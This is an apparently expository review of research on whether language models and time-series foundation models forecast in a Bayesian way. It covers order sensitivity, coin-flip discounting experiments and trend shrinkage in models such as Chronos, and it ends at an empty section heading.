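The discount rule with γ = 0.9 illustrates their argument. Its forecast for heads is 0.40 after HHHHHTTTTT and 0.60 after TTTTTHHHHH. If one coin produced the flips, the forecast under a uniform prior is 0.5, and either discounted forecast adds about 0.029 bits to the expected loss. Averaging the two forecasts gives 0.5 and removes the extra loss. Chlon and colleagues prove more generally that the average extra loss from using a single order equals the extra loss of the order-averaged forecast plus a nonnegative amount due to order sensitivity.

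The tests used two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on sequences of 256 symbols. A uniform forecast was mixed into the model's own with a weight of 1% to avoid infinite losses. The table gives the model's extra log loss on the next symbol, compared with the KT estimator or its equivalent for four-symbol alphabets.

| Task | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | 0.020 bits | 0.011 bits |
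| Four symbols | 0.039 bits | 0.022 bits |

In a related comparison that averaged the forecasts over different orders, the gap for two symbols was only 0.0022 and 0.0010 bits. Order sensitivity therefore seems to account for about nine-tenths of the extra loss.

These results don't show that the models give old flips as much weight as recent ones. After 256 flips of a fixed coin, a predictor that discounts old flips with γ = 0.94 would lose about 0.020 bits per flip, and one with γ = 0.96 about 0.012. Averaging over all orders would hide the discounting, because every flip would then have the same average weight. So a model can be "Bayesian in expectation" and still rely mostly on the last 20 flips. The extra loss may have causes other than discounting, and checking this requires fitting a forgetting rate to the model's forecasts.

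Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a non-Bayesian baseline that uses the observed frequencies as its forecast. After three heads and no tails, for example, this baseline gives tails a probability of zero. With four symbols and only one observation, the 7-billion-parameter model's forecast was 3.3 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the baseline. The gap fell to 0.76 bits after four observations and 0.001 after 256, by which point the Bayesian forecast and the baseline nearly coincide. Against a baseline that first adds 1 to each count, the differences were small and inconsistent, as expected, because adding 1 is the Bayesian rule for a uniform prior. Neither baseline discounts old observations or allows for switches, so the comparison can't distinguish a Bayesian forecaster that assumes a fixed source from one that doesn't.

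The fit was worse on a harder task, in which the 7-billion-parameter model had to infer a noisy linear rule from pairs of digits. Its extra loss was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100 pairs.

The evidence that the network counts is better. A simple linear formula could recover the number of 1s and the length of the sequence almost perfectly from the network's internal activity. Chlon and colleagues then copied a small part of this activity from one prompt into another with different counts. This moved the network's output 85% to 88% of the way to its output for the first prompt. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

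### Where the order sensitivity comes from

A transformer receives a signal that marks each token's position. Chlon and colleagues tested the influence of this signal by restarting the position numbers at every example in the prompt, without retraining the model. On a prediction task with exchangeable examples, this reduced the variance of the forecasts across orderings of the examples by a factor of 21, while the loss rose by about 3%. On another task, where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss more than fivefold and made the forecasts more sensitive to order.

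Small networks trained from scratch on coins with fixed biases were unaffected by order when they had no position signal and pooled all the flips together. With any of four standard position signals, the variance across orders was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. Over 200 flips, the average loss across orders was about 0.002 bits per flip higher than the KT estimator's, and the loss on the worst order in the sample was 0.005 to 0.010 higher.

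Chlon and colleagues conclude that the position signal causes the problem. But the variance for the pretrained Qwen model was about 0.005, thousands of times higher than in these small networks. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that the position signal makes order sensitivity possible and that training largely determines its strength.

The benefit of averaging over orders also varies in practical tasks. On 1,200 exam questions with eight worked examples each, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered the loss by only 0.003 bits per question. When models answered from a set of retrieved passages, averaging over passage orders lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen and 0.014 for Llama 3.1.

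### Building in or training for order-invariance

Ye and Namkoong tried three ways of making a transformer ignore order:

- **Shuffling:** train on the same examples in many different orders.
- **A penalty:** add a term to the training loss when the forecast for the next item differs from the forecast for the one after it.
- **A different design:** remove the position signal, combine each input with its output in a single token, and restrict which tokens can draw on which others.

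Ye and Namkoong compared the networks on regression problems with a known Bayesian solution. The redesigned network did best, although it had only 0.2 million parameters while the ordinary GPT-2-style network had 9 million. Even after training on sequences of only eight examples, it predicted well on longer ones. The continuations it generated also matched the correct uncertainty about the hidden rule far better than the ordinary network's did. Removing just the position signal from the ordinary network also helped a lot. Problems with more input variables were harder. The tests used only artificial data.

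A network that ignores the order of its inputs can still break exchangeability. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A predictor assigns probability 2/3 to a 1 on each of the first two flips, whatever the first result. On the third flip, its probability for a 1 is the share of 0s so far. The order of the first two flips doesn't affect the third forecast, but the average forecast for a 1 falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and exchangeability requires that average to be the same on every flip.

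Mittal and colleagues also compared an order-blind design, in which all examples can draw on one another, with the standard design, in which each example can draw only on earlier ones. The two did about equally well at the lengths used in training. On longer sequences, the standard design was about 10% better, and it needed up to 20% less training data. It also takes less computation to run, because it can reuse earlier calculations that the order-blind design has to redo whenever a new example arrives. Generating a sequence of length T takes computation proportional to T² in the standard design and T³ in the order-blind one.

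This result conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems, because each example in Ye and Namkoong's redesigned network also uses information only from itself and earlier examples. The network's advantage may therefore have come mostly from removing the position signal.

Order-invariance suits data such as tables, where row order is usually arbitrary. *TabMGP* (2025) generates further rows with TabPFN, an order-invariant network trained on artificial exchangeable tables, and measures uncertainty from how much those rows vary.

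An order-blind network can't distinguish HHHHHTTTTT from HTHTHTHTHT, so it lacks the information it needs when the source changes. On a long record from the two alternating coins, the counts give almost no information about which coin is in use, and the network's loss approaches 1 bit per flip. A predictor given the identity of the current coin would have a loss of 0.81 bits per flip, and even one that used only the previous flip would have a loss of 0.96.

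### Tests from 2026

The studies from 2026 used small open models or networks trained for the purpose, so they don't show how the year's largest commercial models behave. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had two open models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, answer the same question repeatedly, with the earlier answers kept in the prompt. In an example with Llama 3.1, the average forecast shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

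Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. With the two alternating coins, for example, the forecast that starts at 0.70 also settles, coming within 0.01 of 0.5 after 29 steps, although the forecaster expects the coins to keep switching forever.

Some of the early drift may come from the unusual format. On one set of commonsense questions, Llama 3.1 answered 78% correctly when asked directly but only 50% when it produced a series of answers. Starting the series with five separately generated answers restored its accuracy and reduced the drift. Training the model to make its early forecasts match its later ones reduced the drift further but did not always make its stated probabilities more accurate.

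A model can also fail these tests even when it has no reason to expect change. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on choices between options whose average rewards were unknown but fixed within each task. Their ideal for comparison was Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best.

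One test sorted the past choices from lowest to highest reward, which should make no difference to a Bayesian who assumes fixed rewards. Another replaced the individual rewards for each option with values that had the same average. All the networks failed both tests. Two versions that could also predict rewards failed the martingale test in all but two settings. However, with 5,000 samples per test, even small departures can produce very low p-values. Some networks still earned nearly as much as Thompson sampling.

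Chen and colleagues then made two of the networks ignore order. Sorting no longer affected them, but they still failed the other tests. Rewards had never changed during these networks' training, so imperfect learning explains their failures better than an assumption that rewards switch. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) likewise treats approximate exchangeability as typical of trained transformers, even when their training data come from fixed tasks.

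Training can also teach a model when order matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to predict people's responses in psychology experiments, shuffling the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. Shuffling barely changed the predictions in one experiment, where people picked the odd one out of three objects and no trial depended on another. It did change them in the other, where people chose between payments at different times and each offer depended on the previous answer.

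## Coin-flip experiments with language models

Researchers have used coin flips to measure how fast old evidence loses influence on a model's forecasts. Shuffling a record can show that the forecasts depend on order, but it can't measure this rate. In most of the coin-flip experiments, a model sees a series of flips and gives a probability for the next one. In others, the model makes up the flips itself, and the results are almost the opposite.

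### A preference for heads

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open language models 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads, some heavily.

In a second test, the prompts stated the coin's bias, for example that it lands on heads 20% of the time. Base models, which are not tuned to follow instructions, still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated bias. Tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%. Size made little difference among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

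Showing the models actual flips worked better. Their forecasts were noticeably closer to the true bias after three flips and closer still after longer records, but a gap remained after 100 flips. In the Pythia family, the largest model's forecasts were usually further from the true bias than those of the smaller models.

Later work suggests that a stated bias does affect tuned models, but more in their answers to questions about the coin than in their next-flip predictions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, compared a model's probability for the next flip with its answer to a question such as how many heads to expect in 100 tosses. Llama-3.1-8B's probability of heads on the next flip rose by 7.4 percentage points when a record of 64 flips had 10 points more heads, but by only 0.1 when a quoted source reported a bias 10 points higher. In small models, answers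 to the question instead followed stated numbers closely and written-out flips only weakly.

### Fifty flips of one coin, then fifty of another

In their most relevant test, Gupta and colleagues drew the first 50 flips from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the next 50 from one that lands heads 25% of the time. The prompt did not mark the switch. They then found the discount factor γ for which the discount rule best matched each model's forecasts.

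All eight published values are below 1. The table adds the memory length, 1/(1 − γ), and the typical error for a fair coin that never changes, calculated from the variance formula for discounted forecasts.

| Model | Fitted discount factor | Memory in flips | Typical error on a fixed fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 0.30 |
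| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.21 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 0.11 |

For comparison, a plain average of 100 flips would have a typical error of 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.31, the latest flip alone has 69% of the weight, so the forecast crosses 50% almost every time the outcome changes. On a fair coin, this forecaster would lose about 0.95 bits more per flip than one that always answered 50%.

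These errors are hypothetical because they assume that the models would discount old flips just as fast if the coin never changed. Gupta and colleagues fitted the discount factors on a sequence in which the coin's bias did change, so some discounting was correct. For that sequence, a factor of about 0.88 minimizes the average squared error between the forecasts and the true bias. Phi-2 and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B have almost exactly this factor, and Mistral-7B-Instruct discounts slightly too slowly. The other five models discount too fast even for this sequence.

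A factor below 1 also doesn't show that a model discounts at a steady rate. The run-length method doesn't discount at a steady rate, but its forecasts would move from about 0.75 to about 0.25 after the switch, so its best-fitting discount factor would also be below 1. Overconfidence could also lower the fitted factor, because forecasts near 0 or 1 resemble those of a forecaster who has seen only a few flips. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to fit the same model on a coin whose bias doesn't change.

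Gupta and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models generally have much lower factors. In their three pairs of base and tuned models, tuning lowered the factor from 0.49 to 0.31 for Gemma and from 0.88 to 0.47 for Llama, but raised it from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral. These results are too few and too mixed to establish a general effect of tuning.

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, repeated the fitting with base and tuned versions of these three models. In one task, a die's most common face changed halfway through 100 rolls. In the other, the mean of a series of numbers fell from 2 to −2. All the fitted factors were again below 1, and the tuned models' factors were lower than the base models'. But both tasks included a real change, which was also the main weakness of the coin test.

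The two studies also differ on the role of attention. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much attention a model gave to a group of flips and the quality of its forecast. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts for the die fit the discount rule much more closely when the model gave more attention to past rolls (attention had a correlation of −0.85 with the size of the mismatch). The studies measured different things, so neither result refutes the other.

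### Two kinds of wrong prior

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mainly from "miscalibrated priors" and not from faulty updating. They mostly mean that the models start out preferring heads, which is a wrong prior about the coin's bias. A forecaster can also have a wrong prior about how often coins change, and more data affects the two errors differently.

Suppose a forecaster starts as if it had already seen seven heads and three tails. It then sees 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 25% of the time, and 25 of them are heads. Its forecast is (7 + 25)/110, or 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster with a uniform prior. After 1,000 flips, the two forecasts differ by less than half a percentage point. A forecaster that discounts older flips with γ = 0.9 has a typical error of 0.10 on this coin after both 100 and 1,000 flips.

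The discount rule in Gupta and colleagues' fits shrinks the prior along with the flips. With γ = 0.33, a starting preference for heads keeps less than 4% of its original weight after three flips, so it can't account for errors later in the record. A factor below 1 brought the rule into line with the models, and it changes how a forecaster updates, in effect by assuming that the coin may change. The switch test is therefore better evidence about the models' expectations of change than about their preference for heads.

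The gap that remains after 100 flips of a fixed coin could have either cause, or another such as overconfidence. Longer records would help identify the cause. If the gap kept shrinking with more flips, the prior about the bias would be the more likely explanation.

### One flip per message

Gupta and colleagues put the whole record into one prompt. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead used a conversation in which each message reported one flip and each reply from the model was a fixed acknowledgement. They used 100 flips from coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

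The models' forecasts generally moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. Smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models were often too extreme, approaching 0 or 1 when the Bayesian forecast was near 0.25 or 0.75.

The wording of the prompts may explain some of this overconfidence. The models were told to "Predict the next flip" and to answer only with a letter for heads or tails. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, heads is the best guess on every flip. A model tuned to give the best answer could therefore put nearly all its probability on heads without expecting the coin to land that way every time.

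The format also affected the forecasts. Samanta and colleagues varied the number of flips per message for Qwen 2.5 3B, the model with the largest gap between the conversation and a single prompt. The errors below are average distances from the Bayesian forecast.

| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.215 | 0.182 |

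Always answering 50% would give an average error of roughly 0.18. The model did only slightly better than that in its best format. With one flip per message it did worse, so staying too close to 50% can't have been its only problem there.

These errors are also poor evidence of forgetting. Every request for a forecast included the total numbers of heads and tails so far. Those totals are all a forecaster needs for a coin with a fixed bias, so the model could have made the right forecast without remembering any earlier messages.

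### How many new flips an old record is worth

Li and colleagues came closer to measuring how much models forget earlier flips when the coin is fixed. They gave models a record of up to 64 flips, then 16 new flips of what the prompt called "this coin", and compared how much the old and new flips affected the forecast. A Bayesian who assumes one coin gives every flip equal weight. If old flips count for less, the forecaster is giving new evidence extra weight.

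The 64 old flips influenced Llama-3.1-8B's next-flip probabilities only as much as 17 new ones. If steady discounting were the reason, the discount factor would be about 0.96 and the memory about 26 flips. For the tuned version of the same model, the switch test gave a discount factor of 0.47 and a memory of about 2 flips. These two estimates can't both describe a fixed property of the model.

Two further tests make steady discounting an unlikely explanation. In one, Li and colleagues wrote the 16 new flips on the same line as the old record instead of on a new line. Llama's forecast then did not respond to them at all, although they were the most recent evidence. A Bayesian's forecast would have risen by about 2 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of heads among the new flips. In the other test, the researchers hid the first 48 of the 64 flips when the model made its forecast.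 This removed about two-thirds of the record's effect. Equal weighting predicts a loss of three-quarters, while a memory of two flips predicts almost no loss. (Some information about the hidden flips may have survived, because the model had processed the later flips with the earlier ones in view.)

In some of these tests, a Bayesian who allowed for swapped coins would also have discounted the old record. Suppose the old record contained 48 heads and 16 tails, and the new flips were 4 heads and 12 tails. With uniform priors on the biases, the new flips are about 240 times as probable if they came from a different coin. Even a 1% prior probability of a swap at that point would rise to about 71%.

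A model that expected coin swaps would give old flips less weight whether the prompt listed the flips or just gave their counts. But Li and colleagues found large differences between these two forms when they asked models about the coin. The table shows how many new flips 64 old ones were worth in three of the nine open models they tested.

| Model | Question | Flips written out | Counts only |
|---|---|---|---|
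| Qwen3-32B | Expected heads in 100 tosses | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3-32B | Chance of heads next | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Expected heads in 100 tosses | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Chance of heads next | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Expected heads in 100 tosses | 20 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Chance of heads next | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the 64 flips carried the weight of between 20 and 53 flips when they were written out, and between 9 and 151 when they were given as counts. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. No single expectation about how often coins change could produce this pattern. Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the amount of evidence from the text each time instead of keeping a running count.

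Reasoning before answering largely removed the problem. Three of the open models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 flips then counted as 58 to 67 flips, whether they were given as counts or written out. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64 flips. GPT-6 Sol gave the counts only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the written-out flips.

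This is good evidence that current models can treat a coin as fixed when a prompt describes it that way, but it doesn't show how they would handle an unannounced swap. Counting heads and tails discards the order of the flips. For HHHHHTTTTT, a model that answered from the totals, five heads and five tails, would forecast 50%, whatever the chance of a swap. But a reasoning model could compare the two halves before answering. Running Gupta and colleagues' switch test on reasoning models, alongside a fixed coin, would show which they do.

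### Making up flips

When a model generates a sequence of coin flips, each flip depends on the ones it has already produced. The sequence can show what the model has learned about how random sequences look, but it isn't a forecast of a real coin's flips.

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* tested OpenAI's 2023 models by prompting them to generate flips of a weighted coin with a given probability of tails. GPT-3.5 roughly matched the requested average, but its sequences stayed too close to that average and contained too few long runs. A simple rule reproduced part of this pattern by setting the chance of tails to twice the requested probability minus the share of tails in the last five flips. For a fair coin, if four of the last five flips were tails, the chance of another is 2 × 0.5 − 0.8, or 0.2.

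A rule that depends on the last five flips never changes, and it makes each new flip less likely to match recent outcomes. This differs from expecting the coin to change, though the two may look similar, because a forecaster who expected a change would shift their predictions towards recent outcomes.

The same study also put repeating patterns, such as heads-tails-tails, in the prompt. After a few repetitions, GPT-3.5 continued with random-looking flips, but after more it suddenly began repeating the pattern almost perfectly. In a related test that asked whether a sequence was random, the answers also changed abruptly, from a confident yes to a confident no. The study takes these jumps as a sign that the model selects one hypothesis at a time instead of averaging over several.

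Averaging over hypotheses can also make predictions change quickly. Each flip that fits a fixed pattern doubles the odds of that pattern against a fair coin, so the pattern's probability can rise from 10% to 90% in six or seven flips. A repeating pattern follows a fixed rule, so this jump doesn't mean that the model has detected a change in the source.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, compared coin-flip sequences from six models with sequences from people. More than 94% of the models' sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% of people's. Eight fair flips change sides 3.5 times on average. Most models' sequences changed about five times, even at settings that made their output more random. That is about 71% of the possible changes, compared with about 60% for people.

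Van Koevering and Kleinberg looked for the cause in samples of the kinds of text used for training. They found no sequences of ten or more flips in 500,000 web pages or 500,000 Wikipedia documents, and only 13 genuine ones on a statistics question site. This supports the conjecture that training text contains few real records of flips. The samples also give no sign that the models copied invented sequences, but they cover only a small part of what models train on. The models also produced too many changes when the randomness was described in other ways, such as assigning patients to treatments.

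Formatting also mattered here. Llama 3 changed sides too often (on 65% of flips) with spaces between the letters and too rarely (on 38%) without them.

Newer models still have difficulty making random choices. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested whether six models could choose between two letters with a stated probability. They included Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all with reasoning on. None reliably produced the stated proportions. Showing the models their previous choices did not solve the problem, but giving them a random-number generator helped a great deal.

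### The gambler's fallacy and the hot hand

People make two opposite errors about streaks. The *gambler's fallacy* is the belief that tails is due after a run of heads. The *hot hand* is the belief that a streak will continue, as when basketball fans expect a player who has just scored several times to score again.

Each belief would be correct for some source. Tails becomes more likely after a run of heads if someone draws tickets marked heads or tails from a box without putting them back. A streak is more likely to continue if the source has good and bad spells. For one coin of unknown bias, a streak should also raise the forecast, because it is evidence about the bias. A short streak should make almost no difference only if the forecaster already knows that the coin is fair or has seen a very long record.

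Language models show versions of both errors. When they make up coin flips, they avoid streaks, like people who commit the gambler's fallacy. In Gupta and colleagues' switch test, most of the models' forecasts followed recent outcomes too closely, which resembles the hot-hand fallacy. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports that models playing simulated slot machines sometimes described a run of losses as a hot or cold streak, although the outcomes were independent.

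The two errors can have the same cause. The economist Matthew Rabin argued in 2002 that people who expect too much alternation find ordinary streaks surprising, and so see changes in skill or luck that aren't there. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a fair coin changes sides on 71% of flips, the rate in the sequences that many models generate. After one head, it gives four more in a row a probability of 0.7%, when the true figure is 6.3%. It would therefore count the run about nine times too heavily as evidence against a fair coin. These experiments don't test whether a model's idea of randomness affects its forecasts in this way.

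Angela Yu and Jonathan Cohen (2008) attributed streak effects in people to an expectation that the world may change. In the experiments they analysed, people pressed one of two buttons depending on which of two signals appeared. They responded faster when a signal continued a recent pattern of repetition or alternation, even though the order was random. Yu and Cohen compared a Bayesian forecaster who assumes that the tendency to repeat is fixed with one who thinks it may change at any time. The first would learn that there is no such tendency and its streak effects would fade, while the second would keep responding to recent patterns indefinitely, as people did. They also showed that the discount rule closely approximates the second forecaster's behaviour.

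After a long record, a short streak moves a forecaster that assumes one fixed coin much less than one that discounts older flips. If 1,000 flips include 500 heads and the next five are all heads, the first forecaster raises its forecast from 0.500 to 0.502. The second, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a starting forecast of 0.5, raises it to 0.70. Giving language models a long record of a fixed coin followed by a short streak would therefore test whether they persistently expect change more directly than giving them a sequence with a real switch.

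## Forecasting models on trends, random walks and breaks

Sales, temperatures and prices can drift, cycle and wander as well as switch, so anyone forecasting them has to expect more kinds of change than when forecasting a coin. Developers train *time-series foundation models* on many numerical series so that the models can forecast new series without retraining. Well-known families are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai.

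*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes how these models work. Series differ widely in scale, so the values are rescaled first. The original Chronos then sorts the rescaled values into a fixed set of bins and treats each bin as a token. TimesFM and Moirai instead take in short runs of consecutive values, called *patches*. The network learns to forecast later values from earlier ones, and most models give a range of possible values as well as a single figure. A forecaster can then supply the history of a new series and get a forecast without changing the model's weights, which researchers call *zero-shot* forecasting.

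Zero-shot forecasting, in which a pretrained model predicts a series it wasn't trained on, works well on average. Chen and Wang compare scores from July 2026 on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. They divide each model's loss by the loss of the *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier (for example, the same hour yesterday), so lower is better. Chronos-2 scored 0.485, TimesFM-2.5 0.490 and Moirai-2.0 0.516. The best of the other methods they list, a neural network called N-BEATS, scored 0.816. But in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026), zero-shot models beat fully trained classical methods on only 18 of 30 datasets.

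### A prior made of training series

As with the coin records, the share of each kind of series in the training data acts as a prior. If most rising series in the training data soon levelled off, the lowest-loss forecast for a new rising series also levels off.

Developers control part of this prior directly because they generate some of the training series themselves. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this practice. TimesFM gives synthetic series a 20% weight in training. The original Chronos improved most consistently with about 10% synthetic data, and some newer models train only on synthetic data.

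KernelSynth, the generator behind the original Chronos, draws random curves from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, and its *kernel* gives the covariance between the values at any two times. The generator works in three steps:

1. Pick a few kernels at random from a bank. Some produce straight lines, some smooth wandering, some repeating cycles and some pure noise.
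2. Combine them by adding or multiplying, again at random. Adding a straight-line kernel to a weekly one gives a trend with a weekly cycle on top. Multiplying them gives weekly swings whose size changes steadily over time.
3. Compute the covariance between every pair of times, and draw one random curve that has those covariances.

None of these kernels produces a change point. A curve can bend, but the same kernel applies from beginning to end. Sprangers and colleagues include KernelSynth in their own software, which adds sudden changes of level, trend or variance in a separate step after generating the curve. TimesFM's synthetic series include step functions, so its prior gives breaks some weight. Real training series also contain breaks, but at an unknown rate.

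Gaps in the training mix can reduce a model's accuracy. Sprangers and colleagues trained two small models on synthetic series alone, and both did badly on real hourly data. The hourly training series had no daily cycles, and adding them cut the error by 43% to 63%. The synthetic prior helped most when data were scarce. On the shortest daily, monthly and quarterly histories, its error was 26% to 34% lower than that of the same network trained only on the target data. On full histories, its error was 7% to 17% higher.

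### How far to extend a trend

Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, compared two small Chronos models with four classical methods on 36 series from 19 public datasets, covering subjects such as energy, weather and finance. Each method forecast every series from eight starting points, which makes 1,728 forecasts. Besides the seasonal naive forecast, the classical methods were:

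- **Drift:** start from the last value and keep adding the average past step.
- **Exponential smoothing (ETS):** estimate a level, a slope and a seasonal pattern, giving recent data more weight, and extend the slope in full.
- **Theta:** extend only part of the fitted slope.

Cherif measured the strength of each series' trend as

1 − Var(R)/Var(T + R),

where T is the smoothed trend and R is what remains after removing the trend and the seasonal pattern. The median strength, 0.816, divided the series into two groups. The errors below are average absolute errors, divided by the error of the seasonal naive forecast on the past data.

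| Method | Weaker trends | Stronger trends | All series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt-small | 0.98 | 1.39 | 1.19 |
| Chronos-T5-small | 1.05 | 1.46 | 1.26 |
| Theta | 1.18 | 1.49 | 1.34 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.13 | 1.74 | 1.44 |
| ETS | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.66 |
| Drift | 2.27 | 2.05 | 2.16 |

Across all series, Chronos-Bolt was significantly better than every other method, with moderate effect sizes. A randomly chosen Chronos-Bolt score is lower than a randomly chosen ETS score 29 percentage points more often than it is higher. The margin is 19 points against Theta and 48 against drift. Chronos-Bolt's lead over ETS was significant for series with weaker trends (p = 0.002) but not for those with stronger trends (p = 0.181). By Cherif's count, it won on 78% of the weaker-trend series and 44% of the stronger-trend series.

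To find out why, Cherif generated series with a known trend, a seasonal pattern and noise, and compared the slope of each 24-step forecast with the true slope. Chronos-Bolt's forecasts had 80% of the true slope when the trend was linear and 36% when it was exponential, while ETS's had 102% and 98%. When the true trend was levelling off, ETS's forecasts had 134% of the true slope and Chronos-Bolt's had 49%. When there was no trend, Chronos-Bolt had the lowest error because it added little slope. Cherif concludes that Chronos-Bolt does better on average because it shrinks trends, which helps on the many series whose trends are weak.

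A ratio below 100% isn't necessarily a mistake, because a measured slope is partly chance. Suppose true slopes are normally distributed around zero with a typical size of τ, and the estimate has a standard error of e. The best forecast then extends a fraction

τ²/(τ² + e²)

of the measured slope. Nau's accidental trend of 1.739 per period had a standard error of about 1.09. If slopes are typically about 2 per period, a forecaster should extend 77% of it, and if they are typically about 1, only 46%. The 80% that Chronos-Bolt extended would be right if true slopes were typically twice the standard error.

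Trends also end. If a trend has a 5% chance of stopping for good at each step, the expected rise over 24 steps is 56% of what it would be if the trend were certain to continue, even when the slope is known exactly. A model should therefore shrink the trend it extrapolates when the slope is uncertain or unlikely to last, but not when a long, clean record and outside knowledge both support the trend.

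Shrinkage probably explains only part of Chronos-Bolt's advantage, because Theta extended even less of the linear slope (66%) but had larger errors. Much of ETS's high average error comes from two datasets, electricity demand and a gas furnace. Over the eight datasets whose average trend strength is below the median, the mean error is 2.40 for ETS and 1.10 for Chronos-Bolt. Excluding the electricity and gas furnace datasets, it is 1.11 for ETS and 0.95 for Chronos-Bolt. On the electricity data, the seasonal naive forecast and Theta each had less than a fifth of ETS's error, so ETS may have handled the seasonality poorly.

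The proposed rule is to measure trend strength before forecasting, then use a classical method when the trend is strong and clear and a foundation model when it is weak or uncertain. But an automatic version of this rule did no better than always using the foundation model when Cherif tested it on datasets left out of the fitting. Cherif expects larger models to shrink trends too, but tested only small ones.

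### Why the last value is hard to beat

In a random walk, the last value is in the middle of the possible outcomes, however many steps ahead you forecast. A model can match a forecast that repeats the last value, or beat it by luck in a small sample, but can't beat it in the long run.

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated series. The models received 208 values and forecast the next 48. The table gives each model's average absolute error divided by that of the last-value forecast, so a figure below 1 means the model did better.

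| Simulated series | Chronos-2 | Moirai |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Prices that change by random percentages | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Constant level with occasional jumps | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| Independent normal noise | 0.71 | 0.72 |

For independent noise, the best forecast is the mean, and its error is 1/√2, or about 0.71, times that of repeating the last value. Both models came close to the best forecast for noise around a constant level and for a random walk, although the type of series was not part of their input. Chronos-2's loss on random walks was only 2%, whereas extending the average past step in full would have increased the error by about 7%.

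These results can be fragile. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues added a second, unrelated random walk to the input, Chronos-2's ratio stayed at 1.02 but Moirai's rose from 1.07 to 4.75.

*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) tests Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on random walks with drift. Each model forecasts 200 values from the previous 200, and the paper compares the average step in the forecast with the average step in the input. Chronos-2 reproduces the input's average step fairly well, while TimesFM-2.5 forecasts an average step closer to zero. The paper treats this difference from the input as a bias and recommends Chronos-2 for such series.

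Pulling the estimated drift somewhat towards zero improves accuracy here. The true drifts were at most 0.05 per step, while the average of 200 random steps of typical size 1 has a standard error of 0.07. Even with the largest drift, a forecast that repeats the last value has an expected squared error of 300 at the 200th step, compared with 400 for one that extends the observed average step. For the six drifts in the test, the best policy would be to extend only about 17% of the observed average.

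Jander and colleagues also conclude that both models overestimate persistence. They base this partly on the models' nearly flat forecasts for noisy, weakly correlated series. But a point forecast summarises many possible futures, so it should be smoother than any one of them.

Tests on real asset prices often omit the last-value forecast. In Cherif's benchmark, which includes exchange rates, the closest substitute is the drift method. On the exchange rates, the drift method's error was 2.74 and Chronos-Bolt's was 2.90, about 6% higher. The errors of all six methods fell within this range. The exchange rates also show a weakness in the selection rule, because their measured trend strength was 0.994, almost the maximum. A smoothed trend line follows a random walk closely, so the measure can't distinguish a random walk from a trend that will continue.

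### Series that break

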